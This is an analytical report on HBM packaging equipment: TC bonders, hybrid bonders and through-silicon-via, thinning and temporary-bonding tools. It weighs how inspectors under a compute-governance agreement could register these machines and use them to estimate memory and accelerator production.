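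The estimate for 2026 depends on how much one trusts forecasts. Herald Business reports that the brokerage Sangsangin Securities expected Hanmi to sell 785 billion won of equipment that year. HBM bonders made up about 74% of Hanmi's revenue in the first nine months of 2025. If that share held, Hanmi would sell about 190 HBM bonders in 2026, and if its market share held too, all suppliers together would sell about 270.

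This is probably too high. Hanmi's chairman predicted in March 2026 that revenue would exceed 250 billion won a quarter from the second quarter, according to ZDNet Korea's *한미반도체, 세미콘 차이나서 2.5D TC 본더 첫 전시* (2026). But third-quarter revenue was 181 billion won (박, *한미반도체, 3분기 영업익 34% 증가…SK하이닉스 감사패도*, 2026). Hanmi attributes part of the weakness to exchange rates and to deliveries that it will count in the fourth quarter. It is also selling more equipment for other kinds of packaging, so HBM bonders may now make up less than 74% of the total.

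Production plans are less useful than sales. In June 2024, a broker reported that Hanmi could build 22 TC bonders a month and planned to reach about 35 a month in 2025. That would be 420 a year, well above any of the estimates here. The same broker expected sales of 1 trillion won in 2025, but Hanmi sold 576.7 billion. The spare capacity may not last, though. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag* that the company is expanding output and has warned that demand could exceed supply from 2027.

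Reports of expected orders need similar caution. TrendForce's sources thought SK Hynix would order about 100 bonders in March 2026. Hanmi's January and June orders total only about 18. ASMPT and Hanwha may have received the rest, SK Hynix may have spread its purchases over a longer period, or the large order may never have happened.

The industry therefore probably buys about 200 HBM bonders a year, give or take several dozen. That is close to the number of immersion machines ASML sells each year, and small enough for auditors to trace every bonder.

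### Does the number of bonders measure stacking capacity?

The bonders in a fleet can differ greatly in speed. Hanmi's dual bonder, introduced in 2017, was about twice as productive as earlier machines. Hanmi has since released the TC Bonder 4 for HBM4 and an upgraded version for SK Hynix. It also plans a "Wide" model for the larger dies of later generations, but its launch has slipped from late 2026 to 2027. A plant could raise its capacity by replacing 50 old machines with 50 new ones, and the total in an inspector's register would stay the same.

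The number of bonding heads is a better indication of capacity than the number of machines, and it is easy to check on a factory floor. The seven machines that SK Hynix ordered from ASMPT have two heads each, while one of the designs that Hanmi accuses Hanwha of copying has four, arranged in two modules. A four-head machine won't necessarily stack twice as fast as a two-head one, since the heads may have to share a camera or wait for the same die feeder. Price is a poor guide to capacity, since ASMPT's two-head machines cost more than Hanmi's machines usually do.

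Patel and colleagues make a more serious objection to relying on new bonders, arguing that a memory maker can run older machines more slowly without adding much to its costs. For that reason, they call advanced machines such as Hanmi's bonders for HBM3, which export controls restrict from sale to China, "not that instrumental". They consider the tools for making through-silicon vias more important.

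Using older, slower bonders would add little to a government's cost of building accelerators in secret. If a $1.9 million bonder works 7,000 hours a year for five years and places 500 dies an hour, its purchase price comes to about 11 cents per die, or $1.30 for a twelve-die stack. An older machine that cost the same but worked at half the speed would raise this to $2.60 per stack. That would add about $10 to the cost of building an accelerator with eight stacks, which sells for thousands of dollars. The 500 dies an hour is an assumption, but even at 100 an hour, halving the speed would add only about $50 per accelerator.

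The calculation leaves out yield, which might be the larger cost. An older bonder may place dies less accurately or heat them less evenly, and these errors matter more when stacks are taller, dies are thinner and bumps are closer together. Patel and colleagues were discussing HBM3, so their argument doesn't show that old machines could build sixteen-die HBM4 at an acceptable yield. A country with older bonders might have to use older memory, which would make each accelerator less capable but wouldn't stop the country from making them.

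The argument also weakens the case for export controls more than the case for counting machines. Refusing to sell new bonders achieves little if old ones are nearly as good, but an inspector can still count the old ones. If the old machines ran at half the speed, the owner would need twice as many, which would take up more floor space and leave more serial numbers to account for. An agreement would have to cover every generation of bonder, because a register of only the latest models would miss the old ones.

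Old machines probably far outnumber new ones. Over ten years, Hanmi has sold SK Hynix about 600 billion won of bonders and other equipment. If most of that was for bonders, it would have bought nearly 200 at the current price, and more if earlier models were cheaper. In December 2025, at most about 25 of the bonders on SK Hynix's HBM4 lines were Hanmi's. Many of the other Hanmi bonders were presumably still making earlier generations of memory. As demand for those products falls, SK Hynix may upgrade the machines, scrap them or sell them, and an inspector would need to know which.

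A register would also have to distinguish HBM bonders from similar machines. Hanmi sells TC bonders for attaching dies to interposers. In July 2026, contract packaging firms ordered more than 50 of ASMPT's machines for bonding chips to substrates, according to Evertiq's *ASMPT secures orders for more than 50 chip-to-substrate bonding tools* (2026). Counting that order as memory equipment would inflate a year's total by about a quarter. Model numbers should usually prevent this mistake, but Kulicke and Soffa's attempt to sell one configurable platform for both logic and memory suggests that owners might be able to convert some machines. An inspector would have to check what those machines were stacking as well as where they were located.

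## Hybrid bonders for taller stacks and stacked logic

The solder bumps inside an HBM stack take up height, and the resin around them conducts heat poorly. Both problems get worse as memory makers add dies. Hybrid bonding needs neither bumps nor resin because it directly joins the copper contacts of two dies and the insulating oxide around them. Foundries already use it to stack logic dies, but memory makers don't yet use it for mass-produced HBM. There are still so few hybrid bonders that an agreement could register nearly all of them before HBM production depends on them.

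### From polishing to annealing

The manufacturer covers each wafer with silicon oxide and sets small copper pads into it. A polishing machine then flattens the surface with an abrasive, chemically reactive slurry. Copper wears faster than oxide, so the surface of each pad ends up slightly below the oxide, an effect called dishing. Engineers want this recess to be a few nanometres deep because the copper will expand later.

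Next, a plasma makes the oxide chemically reactive, and a rinse leaves a very thin film of water on it. The bonder aligns the two surfaces and brings them together at room temperature. The oxide surfaces stick weakly on contact, but the recessed copper pads don't touch yet.

The manufacturer then heats, or anneals, the joined pieces. The oxide surfaces form strong chemical bonds, and the copper, which expands much more than the oxide, fills the hollows until the facing pads meet and fuse. Copper expands by about 17 parts per million per degree Celsius. Heating a pad one micrometre deep by 280°C would raise its surface by about 5 nanometres, or perhaps 10, because the surrounding oxide stops the copper from spreading sideways. Two facing pads could close a gap of 10 to 20 nanometres. If the polisher hollowed out each pad by 20 nanometres, the pads would be 40 nanometres apart and would never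 meet. If it left the copper standing above the oxide, the copper would hold the oxide surfaces apart.

Jaesik Lee, a packaging engineer at SK Hynix's American subsidiary, called hybrid bonding "a very simple process" that is hard to carry out across 16 or 20 layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Chiang's *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing* (2026) identifies dishing and heat as obstacles. Heat is a particular problem for memory because it can damage DRAM cells.

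### Bonding single dies or whole wafers

In wafer-to-wafer bonding, the machine joins two complete wafers face to face, and the manufacturer cuts them into dies afterwards. The machine aligns hundreds of pairs of dies at once. But the dies on both wafers have to be the same size, and the machine can't avoid putting good dies on top of bad ones. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work, about 81% of two-layer stacks and 19% of sixteen-layer stacks will have no bad die.

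Makers of image sensors and flash memory can accept that loss because they usually bond only two wafers. For HBM, manufacturers are mainly developing die-to-wafer bonding, in which they cut up one wafer, test the dies, and place only the good ones. This takes much longer because the bonder has to align each die separately. Cutting the wafer also creates dust.

The distinction matters for a register because a new die-to-wafer bonder is more likely to be for HBM or stacked logic, while a new wafer-to-wafer bonder is more likely to be for cameras or storage. However, a memory maker with very high yields might be able to stack whole DRAM wafers, so an agreement could not safely ignore wafer-to-wafer bonders.

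### Why the bonder is only part of the line

The Dutch company Besi makes the leading die-to-wafer bonder. It places dies to within about 100 nanometres, according to Applied Materials' *Hybrid Bonding at Scale* (2025), a promotional brief by the research firm Futurum. That accuracy allows connections less than 10 micrometres apart. Solder tolerates small differences in height because it flows when it melts. Hybrid bonding joins two rigid surfaces, so a single speck of dust can keep them apart over an area many times wider than the speck.

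The bonder therefore depends on the machines around it. Besi and the American toolmaker Applied Materials sell a combined system called Kinex, which cleans the dies, activates them with plasma, drives off trapped gas, bonds them and measures the alignment. A large system has up to six bonders. These steps all happen in a sealed, very clean enclosure, partly because activated surfaces lose their reactivity over time. Kinex's software limits how long the dies wait, and its built-in measurement shortens an alignment check from one or two hours to about ten minutes.

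Applied Materials brings most of the other processes to the partnership, including etching, deposition, polishing and cleaning. In a joint announcement, Applied Materials (2026) said that packaging now needs the same precision and cleanliness as making the wafers. A contract packaging firm might lack both the equipment and the staff for this, while a chip fab would already have many of the machines. A government that wanted to hide a hybrid bonding line would therefore probably put it inside an existing fab.

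Even a buyer with the right machines needs time to make them work together. On an earnings call in July, Besi (2026) said that its main Taiwanese customer took more than three years to reach acceptable yields and costs with logic dies. A country that smuggled in a few bonders and had no help from the suppliers' engineers might need longer.

### Besi and its competitors

| Supplier | Home country | Hybrid bonding equipment |
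|---|---|---|
| Besi, with Applied Materials | Netherlands and United States | Die-to-wafer bonders, sold separately or in Kinex systems |
| ASMPT | Singapore | Die-to-wafer bonders; planned deliveries to HBM customers in the third quarter of 2025 |
| EV Group | Austria | Mainly wafer-to-wafer bonders |
| SUSS | Germany | Mainly wafer-to-wafer bonders |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Wafer-to-wafer bonders |
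| Hanmi Semiconductor | South Korea | First HBM model in 2020; new model aimed at volume use in 2029 or 2030 |
| Hanwha Semitech | South Korea | Second-generation model unveiled in 2026 |
| SEMES | South Korea | Developing bonders for Samsung, its parent company |
| LG Electronics | South Korea | Expected to finish development by 2028 |

莊 reports in *HBM封裝技術轉向！三星、SK海力士同步決定：HBM4暫不導入混合鍵合* that Besi has about 70% of the world market, and also mentions two Chinese suppliers, Piotech and Naura. The article doesn't specify whether the 70% is a share of revenue or of machines, or whether it includes wafer-to-wafer bonders.

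The Korean companies are preparing for a market that hardly exists yet. Hanmi is spending 100 billion won on a hybrid bonder factory in Incheon, which it planned to open in the second half of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Hybrid Bonder Market Could Hit $2B by 2028* (2025). ASML might also enter the market. According to CNA's *Besi says ASML is not hybrid bonding rival*, the research firm SemiAnalysis said in October that ASML appeared to be developing a hybrid bonder, but Besi's chief executive, Richard Blickman, denied that the two companies were competing. He said ASML was helping to make Besi's machines more accurate.

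For now, an inspector could get most of the relevant records from Besi and Applied Materials. They jointly provide field support for Kinex, so each should have its own record of where a system is and when engineers last visited it. Discrepancies between the two records could reveal mistakes or concealment. But the companies are becoming less independent of each other. Applied Materials plans to increase its stake in Besi from 9% to about 20%, subject to an American antitrust review, according to CNA's *Applied Materials to raise BESI stake to about 20%*. Applied Materials says it won't seek a board seat.

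It is less clear who would hold the records for Samsung. Simply Wall St's *BE Semiconductor Industries (ENXTAM:BESI) After Strong Q2 Results Looks Undervalued* (2026), an investor commentary, says Samsung has chosen Besi as its preferred supplier. On the July call, Blickman said all three HBM makers were testing Besi's machines, but he did not name a winner. If Samsung buys from Besi instead of from its own subsidiary, SEMES, inspectors would have records from outside South Korea.

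### Orders and installed machines

Customers had ordered more than 150 hybrid bonders from Besi by the end of 2025, according to Besi's *BE Semiconductor Industries N.V. Announces Q4-25 and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026). The total had passed 215 by October 2026, according to Besi's *Press Releases* (2026), which implies about 65 orders in less than ten months. Besi says its 2026 orders are already more than double its 2025 total, so it probably sold around 30 that year.

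Fewer machines have been installed than ordered. Delivery takes about six months, and some customers who ordered in the third quarter of 2026 want their machines in the first half of 2027. Besi has therefore probably delivered between 150 and 215 machines. If its 70% market share also applied to orders over the years, all suppliers together would have received about 300 orders.

Many of these machines are in a few places. Blickman said that about 60 are at AP6, one of TSMC's packaging plants, and that a newer plant, AP7, should eventually have about twice AP6's capacity. Besi and Applied Materials have also installed six integrated lines with 30 bonders at an unnamed "leading logic customer". If that customer is TSMC, the 30 may be among the 60 at AP6. If not, it and TSMC together had at least 90 of the machines.

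Public figures do not show where the rest are. Besi does not publish quarterly deliveries, and even its number of customers is uncertain. In February it reported 18 customers at the end of 2025, but in July it reported 15 for the same date and 21 for the end of June. The company may have changed its definition of a customer. An auditor with access to the order book could resolve this quickly.

Outsiders would struggle to estimate the number of machines sold from revenue, because reported prices vary so much. TrendForce's *Hanmi Reportedly Eyes Hybrid Bonders by 2027* (2025) cites an estimate of about 4 billion won per machine, but also reports that Hanmi's chairman put the price at more than 10 billion. Sales of 100 billion won could thus mean 25 machines or fewer than ten. The chairman was arguing that customers should keep buying his cheaper TC bonders, so he had a reason to choose a high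 figure. The estimates may also include different amounts of surrounding equipment. SK Hynix reportedly paid about 20 billion won in March 2026 for a single system with tools from both Besi and Applied Materials.

### When HBM will need hybrid bonding

A memory stack can't be much taller than the logic die beside it, because the same cold plate cools both. Lee explained that HBM4's height limit is 775 micrometres because that is the thickness of a standard logic wafer. If we ignore the base die, this allows about 48 micrometres for each die and its adjacent gap in a sixteen-die stack, and about 39 in a twenty-die stack. Hybrid bonding nearly eliminates the gaps, leaving more room for silicon.

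The alternative is to allow taller stacks. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, had already raised the height limit from 720 to 775 micrometres for HBM4. Lin reported in April 2025 that this reduced the immediate need for hybrid bonding. In March 2026, ZDNet Korea's *차세대 HBM '두께 완화' 본격화…삼성·SK 본딩 기술 향방은* reported that JEDEC's members were discussing limits of 825 to 900 micrometres or more for stacks of twenty dies. At 900 micrometres, each die would have 45 micrometres, nearly as much as in current sixteen-die stacks. One of ZDNet Korea's sources said some in the industry think even 50 extra micrometres would be enough.

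Reports differ on whether the limit has already been raised. In July, Lin reported discussions of 900 to 1,000 micrometres, while 莊 wrote that JEDEC had already raised it to 1,000. 莊's claim is probably wrong or premature, since Lee still described the limit as 775 in late August.

Memory makers and foundries have reasons to want a higher limit. It would let memory makers keep using their TC bonders instead of paying for new lines. TSMC is developing accelerators with stacked logic dies, which would make the logic tens of micrometres thicker and leave room for taller memory beside it. ZDNet Korea reports that Nvidia and Amazon plan to use this stacking technology, called SoIC.

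| Company | Position on hybrid bonding for HBM in 2026 | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Not ready for HBM4E; HBM5 at the earliest | Would have to buy the machines |
| Samsung | Some use in sixteen-die HBM4E at the earliest, according to ZDNet Korea | Would have to buy the machines, but owns SEMES |
| Micron | Testing Besi's machines, according to Besi | Would have to buy the machines |
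| Hanmi | A 900-micrometre limit would delay mass production by five years | Leads the market for TC bonders |
| Besi | Extra height won't remove the need; HBM4E is possible | Leads the market for hybrid bonders |

Herald Business' *한미반도체 “세계 1위 TC본더 5년 연장 가능성”* (2026) attributes the five-year estimate to Hanmi, which would gain from such a delay. It is unclear when the five years begin. If Hanmi meant five years from 2026, the estimate is hard to reconcile with the company's plan to have a hybrid bonder in volume use by 2029 or 2030.

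Besi has the opposite interest. Blickman argued that taller stacks would not run faster or cooler, and that all three memory makers had kept developing hybrid bonding after the earlier height increase. He has a point about heat, but Samsung and SK Hynix are working on other ways to remove it. According to 莊, Samsung adds heat-conducting paths inside the package, and SK Hynix puts pieces of heat-conducting silicon in the stack. SK Hynix claims this reduces thermal resistance by more than 30%.

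SK Hynix's position is more informative than either supplier's because SK Hynix will decide what to buy for its own lines. Tom's Hardware also cites a Counterpoint Research forecast that hybrid bonding will enter full-scale HBM production around 2029 or 2030. That would fit Besi's experience at TSMC, since a memory maker that began serious testing in 2026 and needed three years would finish in 2029. But earlier forecasts have been too optimistic. Samsung publicly committed in May 2025 to using hybrid bonding for HBM4, and Chiang now reports that process problems and costs threaten even the HBM5 date. Negotiators should probably plan for adoption in about 2030 and allow for further delay.

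Inspectors should get some notice before memory makers buy many hybrid bonders. A source quoted by DIGITIMES says JEDEC usually settles important standards a year to a year and a half before commercial production. A decision to keep the limit low for twenty-die stacks would be an early sign that those purchases were coming.

### Registering the machines while there are few

Hybrid bonders would be easier to trace than TC bonders, many of which are old machines that owners have moved, upgraded or scrapped. Most of Besi's hybrid bonders are only a few years old, and the company has about 20 customers. Auditors could check every machine against the sales ledger and then record new ones as suppliers delivered them.

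That would be harder after memory makers adopted the technology. TrendForce cites a forecast of a 2.8 trillion won market by 2028, on the assumption that half of HBM production would use hybrid bonding. The date now looks much too early, but 2.8 trillion won would buy about 700 machines at 4 billion won each, more than twice the estimated number that customers have ordered so far. An auditor who began after adoption would also have several more suppliers to deal with.

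A register that missed even a few hybrid bonders could miss a large amount of production. If a hybrid bonder places 500 dies an hour for 7,000 hours a year, the same assumptions as for the TC bonder earlier, it would place 3.5 million dies a year. An accelerator with eight stacks of sixteen dies needs 128, so one bonder could stack the memory for about 27,000 accelerators a year before losses, and a Kinex system with six bonders could do so for about 160,000. The real speed may be quite different.

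The calculation is much less useful for stacked logic. An accelerator might need only four hybrid-bonded logic dies, and the same machine could then serve 875,000 accelerators a year. Placing large logic dies accurately may take longer, but the ceiling would still be too high to help an inspector.

The owner of a hybrid bonder may not be making accelerators. TSMC uses hybrid bonding to attach memory to AMD's X3D processors, according to CNA's *Applied Materials becomes largest shareholder of advanced packaging firm BESI*, and these go into ordinary computers. Blickman said Apple's M5 laptop processor also uses it, and he expects high-end smartphones to follow. Another growing use is co-packaged optics, which places optical connections next to a chip. One of Besi's newest customers is a hyperscaler, a company that runs very large data centres, and Blickman thought it probably wanted the machine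 for wearable devices such as smart glasses. With the wafer-to-wafer bonders at image sensor and flash memory plants included, most of the machines on a register could soon have nothing to do with AI.

This is a strong objection to treating a new hybrid bonder as a sign of accelerator production, but a weaker one to registering it. Inspectors would use the register to find plants that could switch to HBM or stacked accelerators and check whether they have. Those plants could keep making cameras or laptop chips. Registering a few hundred machines would cost little, but companies would have to reveal plans that they prefer to keep from competitors. Blickman would not even name the customers that ordered in the last quarter. The agreement could limit this problem by having companies give serial numbers and locations to a small inspection body and keep product details at the plant.

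It could also apply different rules to the two kinds of bonder. Owners of die-to-wafer machines might have to report regularly on what they stack, while image sensor and flash makers would have to report only when they moved, sold or converted a wafer-to-wafer machine. The register that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose already names both kinds, so it would mainly need separate reporting duties for each.

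Even a complete register would not put a limit on the number of accelerators. As long as TC bonders can build useful HBM, a government can avoid hybrid bonding, and it could keep making twelve-die stacks after commercial producers had moved on. A government that designed its own accelerators could also exceed JEDEC's height limit and shape the cold plate to fit the taller stack, though cooling would be somewhat worse. Hybrid bonders would then be necessary for the most competitive accelerators, but not for every accelerator that an agreement might limit.

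## Tools for through-silicon vias, wafer thinning and temporary bonding

TC bonders and hybrid bonders stack dies that the memory maker has already prepared. The memory maker must first put through-silicon vias (TSVs) in nearly every die and grind the wafer to a fraction of its original thickness. These steps require other machines, which a government would still need if it avoided hybrid bonders or relied on old TC bonders.

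Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, describe the via tools as the main bottleneck in converting ordinary DRAM production to HBM, and say the industry now quotes HBM capacity as TSV capacity. An inspector who knew how many wafers a company could put vias in could therefore estimate fairly well how much HBM it could make. But most of the machines also have other uses, which complicates the estimate.

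### Etching and filling the vias

An ordinary DRAM wafer goes through about 700 process steps. HBM adds around 19, ten on the front of the wafer and nine on the back, according to Applied Materials' *HBM*. That count covers only what the company calls "materials engineering", so it probably leaves out steps such as gluing the wafer to a carrier.

To make the vias, the manufacturer covers the wafer with a mask that has an opening for each one. An etcher then exposes the wafer to a fluorine plasma, which etches the bare silicon. Fluorine alone would etch sideways as well as down, so after a few seconds the machine switches to another gas, which coats the hole with a thin polymer. When the machine switches back to fluorine, an electric field drives ions straight down. The ions clear the polymer from the bottom of the hole but leave it on the walls, so the hole gets deeper without getting much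 wider. The etcher repeats this cycle many times. Lam Research, an American toolmaker, calls this a "rapidly alternating process" in Silicon Semiconductor's *High memory bandwidth in the spotlight*.

A deposition tool first lines the hole with insulating oxide, which keeps current from leaking into the silicon. It works at a low temperature to protect the circuits already on the wafer. Another tool adds a metal barrier, which keeps copper atoms from spreading and damaging the memory cells, and then a thin "seed" layer of copper. The wafer then goes into a plating bath, where an electric current deposits more copper on the seed. Additives in the bath slow the plating near the mouth of the hole, so that it fills from the bottom up. Any gap in the seed layer can leave an empty pocket in the via. After plating, a polisher removes the excess copper from the surface.

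Applied Materials says the standard HBM via is 5 micrometres in diameter and expects the next generation to shrink to 3 micrometres or less. In August 2026 the company was promoting a plating tool for vias narrower than 3 micrometres and more than ten times as deep as they are wide (An and Zhao, 2026, *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era*). In a die 50 micrometres thick, a 5-micrometre via is ten times as deep as it is wide, and a 3-micrometre via would be about 17 times as deep as it is wide. Plasma reaches the bottom of narrow holes less easily, so the same etcher may process fewer wafers an hour as vias shrink, unless the dies get thinner too.

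### Gluing, grinding and releasing the wafer

The dies in current HBM are 30 to 50 micrometres thick, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding*, so the manufacturer grinds away about 95% of a 775-micrometre wafer. An and Zhao say that HBM dies are about a twenty-fifth as thick as conventional DRAM. If the comparison is with an unthinned wafer, the dies would be about 31 micrometres thick, at the low end of that range.

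The adhesive between the wafer and its glass or silicon carrier has to be very even in thickness. The grinder cuts parallel to the carrier, so if the adhesive is 3 micrometres thicker on one side, the wafer ends up 3 micrometres thinner on that side. That is a tenth of the thickness of a 30-micrometre die.

A coarse grinding wheel removes most of the silicon, and a finer one smooths what is left. The grinder stops just short of the vias, because cutting into them would smear copper across the silicon. An etcher then removes the last few micrometres of silicon, leaving the copper tips protruding. The manufacturer insulates the back of the wafer, polishes it and adds contacts. It may also deposit a film to counteract warping.

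The last step is to release the wafer from the carrier. Some machines slide or peel the two apart, while others shine a laser through the carrier to break down the layer that holds them together. Ordinary laser light passes through glass carriers, and EV Group has worked with the research centre imec on an infrared laser that can release wafers through silicon carriers.

The top die in a stack needs no vias, because nothing sits above it, and manufacturers leave it much thicker so that it survives handling. A twelve-die stack therefore has eleven memory dies with vias. An inspector who counted all twelve would underestimate by about 8% how many stacks a given via capacity could support. For eight-die stacks, the error would be about 12%.

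### Who makes the tools

| Step | Main suppliers | Other common uses |
|---|---|---|
| Deep etching | Lam Research and Applied Materials (United States), Tokyo Electron (Japan), SPTS (United Kingdom, owned by the American firm KLA) | Image sensors, motion sensors, interposers |
| Liner, barrier and seed | Applied Materials and Lam Research, among others | Most kinds of chip |
| Copper plating | Lam Research, Applied Materials | Interposers, solder bumps, chip wiring |
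| Polishing | Applied Materials, Ebara (Japan) | Most kinds of chip |
| Grinding | Disco and Tokyo Seimitsu (Japan) | Almost every chip |
| Temporary bonding and release | EV Group (Austria), SUSS (Germany), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Interposers, power chips, other thin wafers |

Polishing and grinding appear to be the most concentrated of these markets. Patel (2022), in *DISCO Corporation, The World Leader In Semiconductor Capital Equipment*, says that Disco has the leading share in grinders, and that Applied Materials has a majority of the polishing market and Ebara most of the rest. But these tools are also among the least specific, so complete records from two or three suppliers would mostly cover ordinary chipmaking.

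The supply of deep etching tools for HBM may be nearly as concentrated. A Lam executive said all the leading memory makers use its Syndion etcher and SABRE 3D plating tool, according to 3D InCites' *Innovative TSV Processing Is Critical to Enable the AI Era* (2024). They could still buy some of their etchers from other companies. LP Information's *Global TSV Etching Equipment Market Growth 2025-2031* also lists two smaller suppliers, Samco of Japan and GigaLane of South Korea.

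Applied Materials says it receives more than half of all spending on process equipment for HBM packaging. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Lam's claim, because Applied sells tools for many more of the steps. Applied expected this business to bring in more than $600 million in its 2024 financial year, which, given its claimed share, would make the whole market worth roughly $1 billion. Hanmi's figures imply that HBM bonders brought in $348 million in the first nine months of 2025. The two figures cover different periods, and Applied's was a forecast, but they suggest that memory makers spend more on preparing the wafers than on stacking the dies.

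It is hard to tell which company leads in temporary bonding. Quartr's *SÜSS MicroTec (SMHN) Investor presentation summary* (2026) calls SUSS the market leader in temporary bonding and release. EV Group's *TechInsights’ 2026 Global Semiconductor Industry Customer Satisfaction Survey* (2026) describes EV Group as the industry's leading supplier of wafer bonders, including permanent ones. Neither company gives its market share, and both have an interest in being seen as the leader. Another German firm, ERS electronic, says that most chipmakers and packaging contractors use its release and warpage-correction machines. An agreement would need records from at least three governments to cover this step.

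### What one kind of tool reveals

A new deep etcher could be for making HBM, image sensors, microphones or motion sensors. Lam's Syndion, for example, also serves makers of image sensors, according to 3D InCites. The etcher's configuration might narrow this down, since one set up for 5-micrometre vias in 300-millimetre wafers would be an odd purchase for a company that makes microphones on smaller wafers. It would not rule out image sensors, many of which are made on 300-millimetre wafers.

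Grinder sales are even weaker evidence of AI chip production. DISCO's *Development of DFG8561* (2025) says the company developed its new 300-millimetre grinder partly because of rising demand from makers of microcontrollers, analogue chips and sensors for cars and home appliances. DISCO's sales records would also miss some transfers, because dealers refurbish and resell old grinders.

Grinding wheels wear out, so an inspector could use repeat orders to estimate how busy a plant's grinders are, but not to tell what the plant is grinding. Thinning a wafer to 40 micrometres removes 735 micrometres of silicon, and thinning one to 100 micrometres for some other chip removes 675. The difference in wheel wear is probably too small to notice.

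Temporary bonders are the most informative of these tools, because a manufacturer that leaves its wafers at least 100 micrometres thick can often manage without a carrier. But a memory maker might be able to avoid buying temporary bonders by using Disco's Taiko process, which Patel describes. Taiko grinds only the middle of the wafer and leaves a thick ring around the edge to keep it stiff. Manufacturers use it mainly for power chips, and it is unclear whether it would work for HBM. A memory maker that used it would depend more heavily on Disco.

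A temporary bonder at a memory maker isn't proof of production either. In SUSS MicroTec's *Conference Call FY 2025* (2026), chief executive Burkhardt Frick said that SUSS had now received HBM orders from all three major memory makers. The machine that SK Hynix ordered was for a research line. The other South Korean customer, presumably Samsung, still had "a lot of underutilized equipment". SUSS's sales of bonding equipment fell in 2025, which Frick attributed to HBM customers still absorbing earlier purchases. An inspector would have been wrong to infer from this that HBM output had fallen, and would have overestimated Samsung's output by assuming that all its machines were in use.

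### Looking for matching purchases

An inspector could learn more from who buys several of these tools together. The table shows which tools different manufacturers typically need, although individual plants vary.

| Manufacturer | Deep etchers | Via plating tools | Temporary bonders | Grinders | TC bonders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary DRAM | No | No | No | Yes | No |
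| Image sensors | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Microcontrollers and analogue chips | Rarely | No | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Silicon interposers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |

A DRAM maker that buys both deep etchers and temporary bonders is probably preparing to stack memory, because ordinary DRAM needs neither. Purchases of the other tools are weaker evidence, since a DRAM maker already has polishers, deposition tools and grinders and could set some aside for HBM. Even buying both etchers and bonders could be innocent, because memory makers also use vias in some stacked DRAM for servers, so an inspector would have to check the product. An interposer line needs almost the same tools as an HBM line, but its owner would usually be a foundry or a packaging contractor, and interposers are relevant to accelerators anyway.

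The quantities should also match, because each wafer passes through all the wafer tools. If a line processes 30,000 wafers a month and each machine runs for 7,000 hours a year, the line has to process about 51 wafers an hour. The speeds below are assumptions for illustration, and the TC bonder figure also assumes 500 dies per wafer.

| Machine | Assumed speed | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deep etcher | 10 wafers an hour | 6 |
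| Via plating tool | 10 wafers an hour | 6 |
| Temporary bonder | 15 wafers an hour | 4 |
| Grinder | 20 wafers an hour | 3 |
| TC bonder | 500 dies an hour | 52 |

An order for six etchers, six plating tools and four temporary bonders would be consistent with one line of this size. If the order had six etchers but no temporary bonders, that would suggest the buyer is making a different product or getting its bonders from a supplier that isn't being tracked.

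The number of TC bonders is harder to match because it depends on yield. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that only about 35% of the dies that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, produces for eight-die HBM3 are good enough to stack. The etchers and grinders would still process whole wafers, but CXMT would discard the bad dies before stacking, so the line would need 18 TC bonders instead of 52. An inspector who found 18 bonders and six etchers could not tell whether the yield was poor or the owner had hidden 34 bonders.

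Matching works badly for small lines. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT devoted only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. At the assumed speeds, one etcher, one plating tool, one temporary bonder and one grinder could have processed them all. A company would probably buy spares, but it might also buy one of each machine for research. If yields are 35% before stacking and 70% afterwards, as Wang and colleagues estimate, such a line could still supply HBM for about 115,000 accelerators a year with eight stacks each.

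Companies can also split the purchases among themselves. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make their own vias and stacks, but Patel and colleagues report that the Chinese packaging contractors JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to do both for CXMT's wafers. CXMT's orders might then resemble those of an ordinary DRAM maker, and Tongfu's those of an interposer plant. Huawei's suppliers also divide the work, with XMC producing HBM wafers and SJSemi packaging them. An inspector would need shipping records as well as sales ledgers to identify which companies exchange wafers and add up their purchases.

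Some of these relationships are easy to spot. Wang and colleagues say that two packaging and testing firms are next to or across the street from CXMT's plant in Hefei, and that one of them, Xinfeng, gets more than 99% of its revenue from CXMT. They don't say that Xinfeng works on HBM, but if it ordered deep etchers and temporary bonders, an inspector could reasonably count those tools as CXMT's.

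Stockpiling can put a long delay between buying tools and using them. CXMT built up years' worth of tools in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues. In August 2025, they forecast that its via capacity would match Micron's by the end of the year, but the estimate of 5,000 wafers a month suggests that it fell far short. Wang and colleagues put CXMT at 1% of the world's HBM wafers in 2025, whereas Lin cites a projection that Micron would account for about 20% of HBM shipments. CXMT may have had the tools and left them idle or in storage, or the forecast may have been wrong. In either case, the purchases would have been a poor guide to how much HBM CXMT was making, though they might still have been a fair indication of how much it could make later.

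### Japanese via tools for Chinese HBM

Patel and colleagues rated via tools above new bonders because a company converting a DRAM line had to buy via tools. In September 2025 they reported that CXMT could still get leading-edge versions of these tools from Japanese suppliers, which they did not name. Tokyo Electron is an obvious candidate, since it makes both deep etchers and temporary bonders. If Patel and colleagues were right, American toolmakers' records would not include some of the most important purchases, and an inspector would need Japan's cooperation.

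The 2026 evidence on which tools matter most is mixed. Wang and colleagues call die stacking "the major obstacle" for CXMT's HBM, which seems to contradict the earlier judgement. But the stacking problems they describe, such as cracked dies and warping, come partly from inexperience, and better bonders would not necessarily solve them. They also expect packaging to be more manageable because export controls restrict it less. They estimate that CXMT loses 65% of its dies before stacking and 30% of its stacks afterwards, which is consistent with that expectation. However, they attribute the first loss to the memory dies' large size and demanding performance requirements, and they don't say how much of it comes from the vias. All of these estimates come from one research firm, SemiAnalysis, so they don't independently confirm one another.

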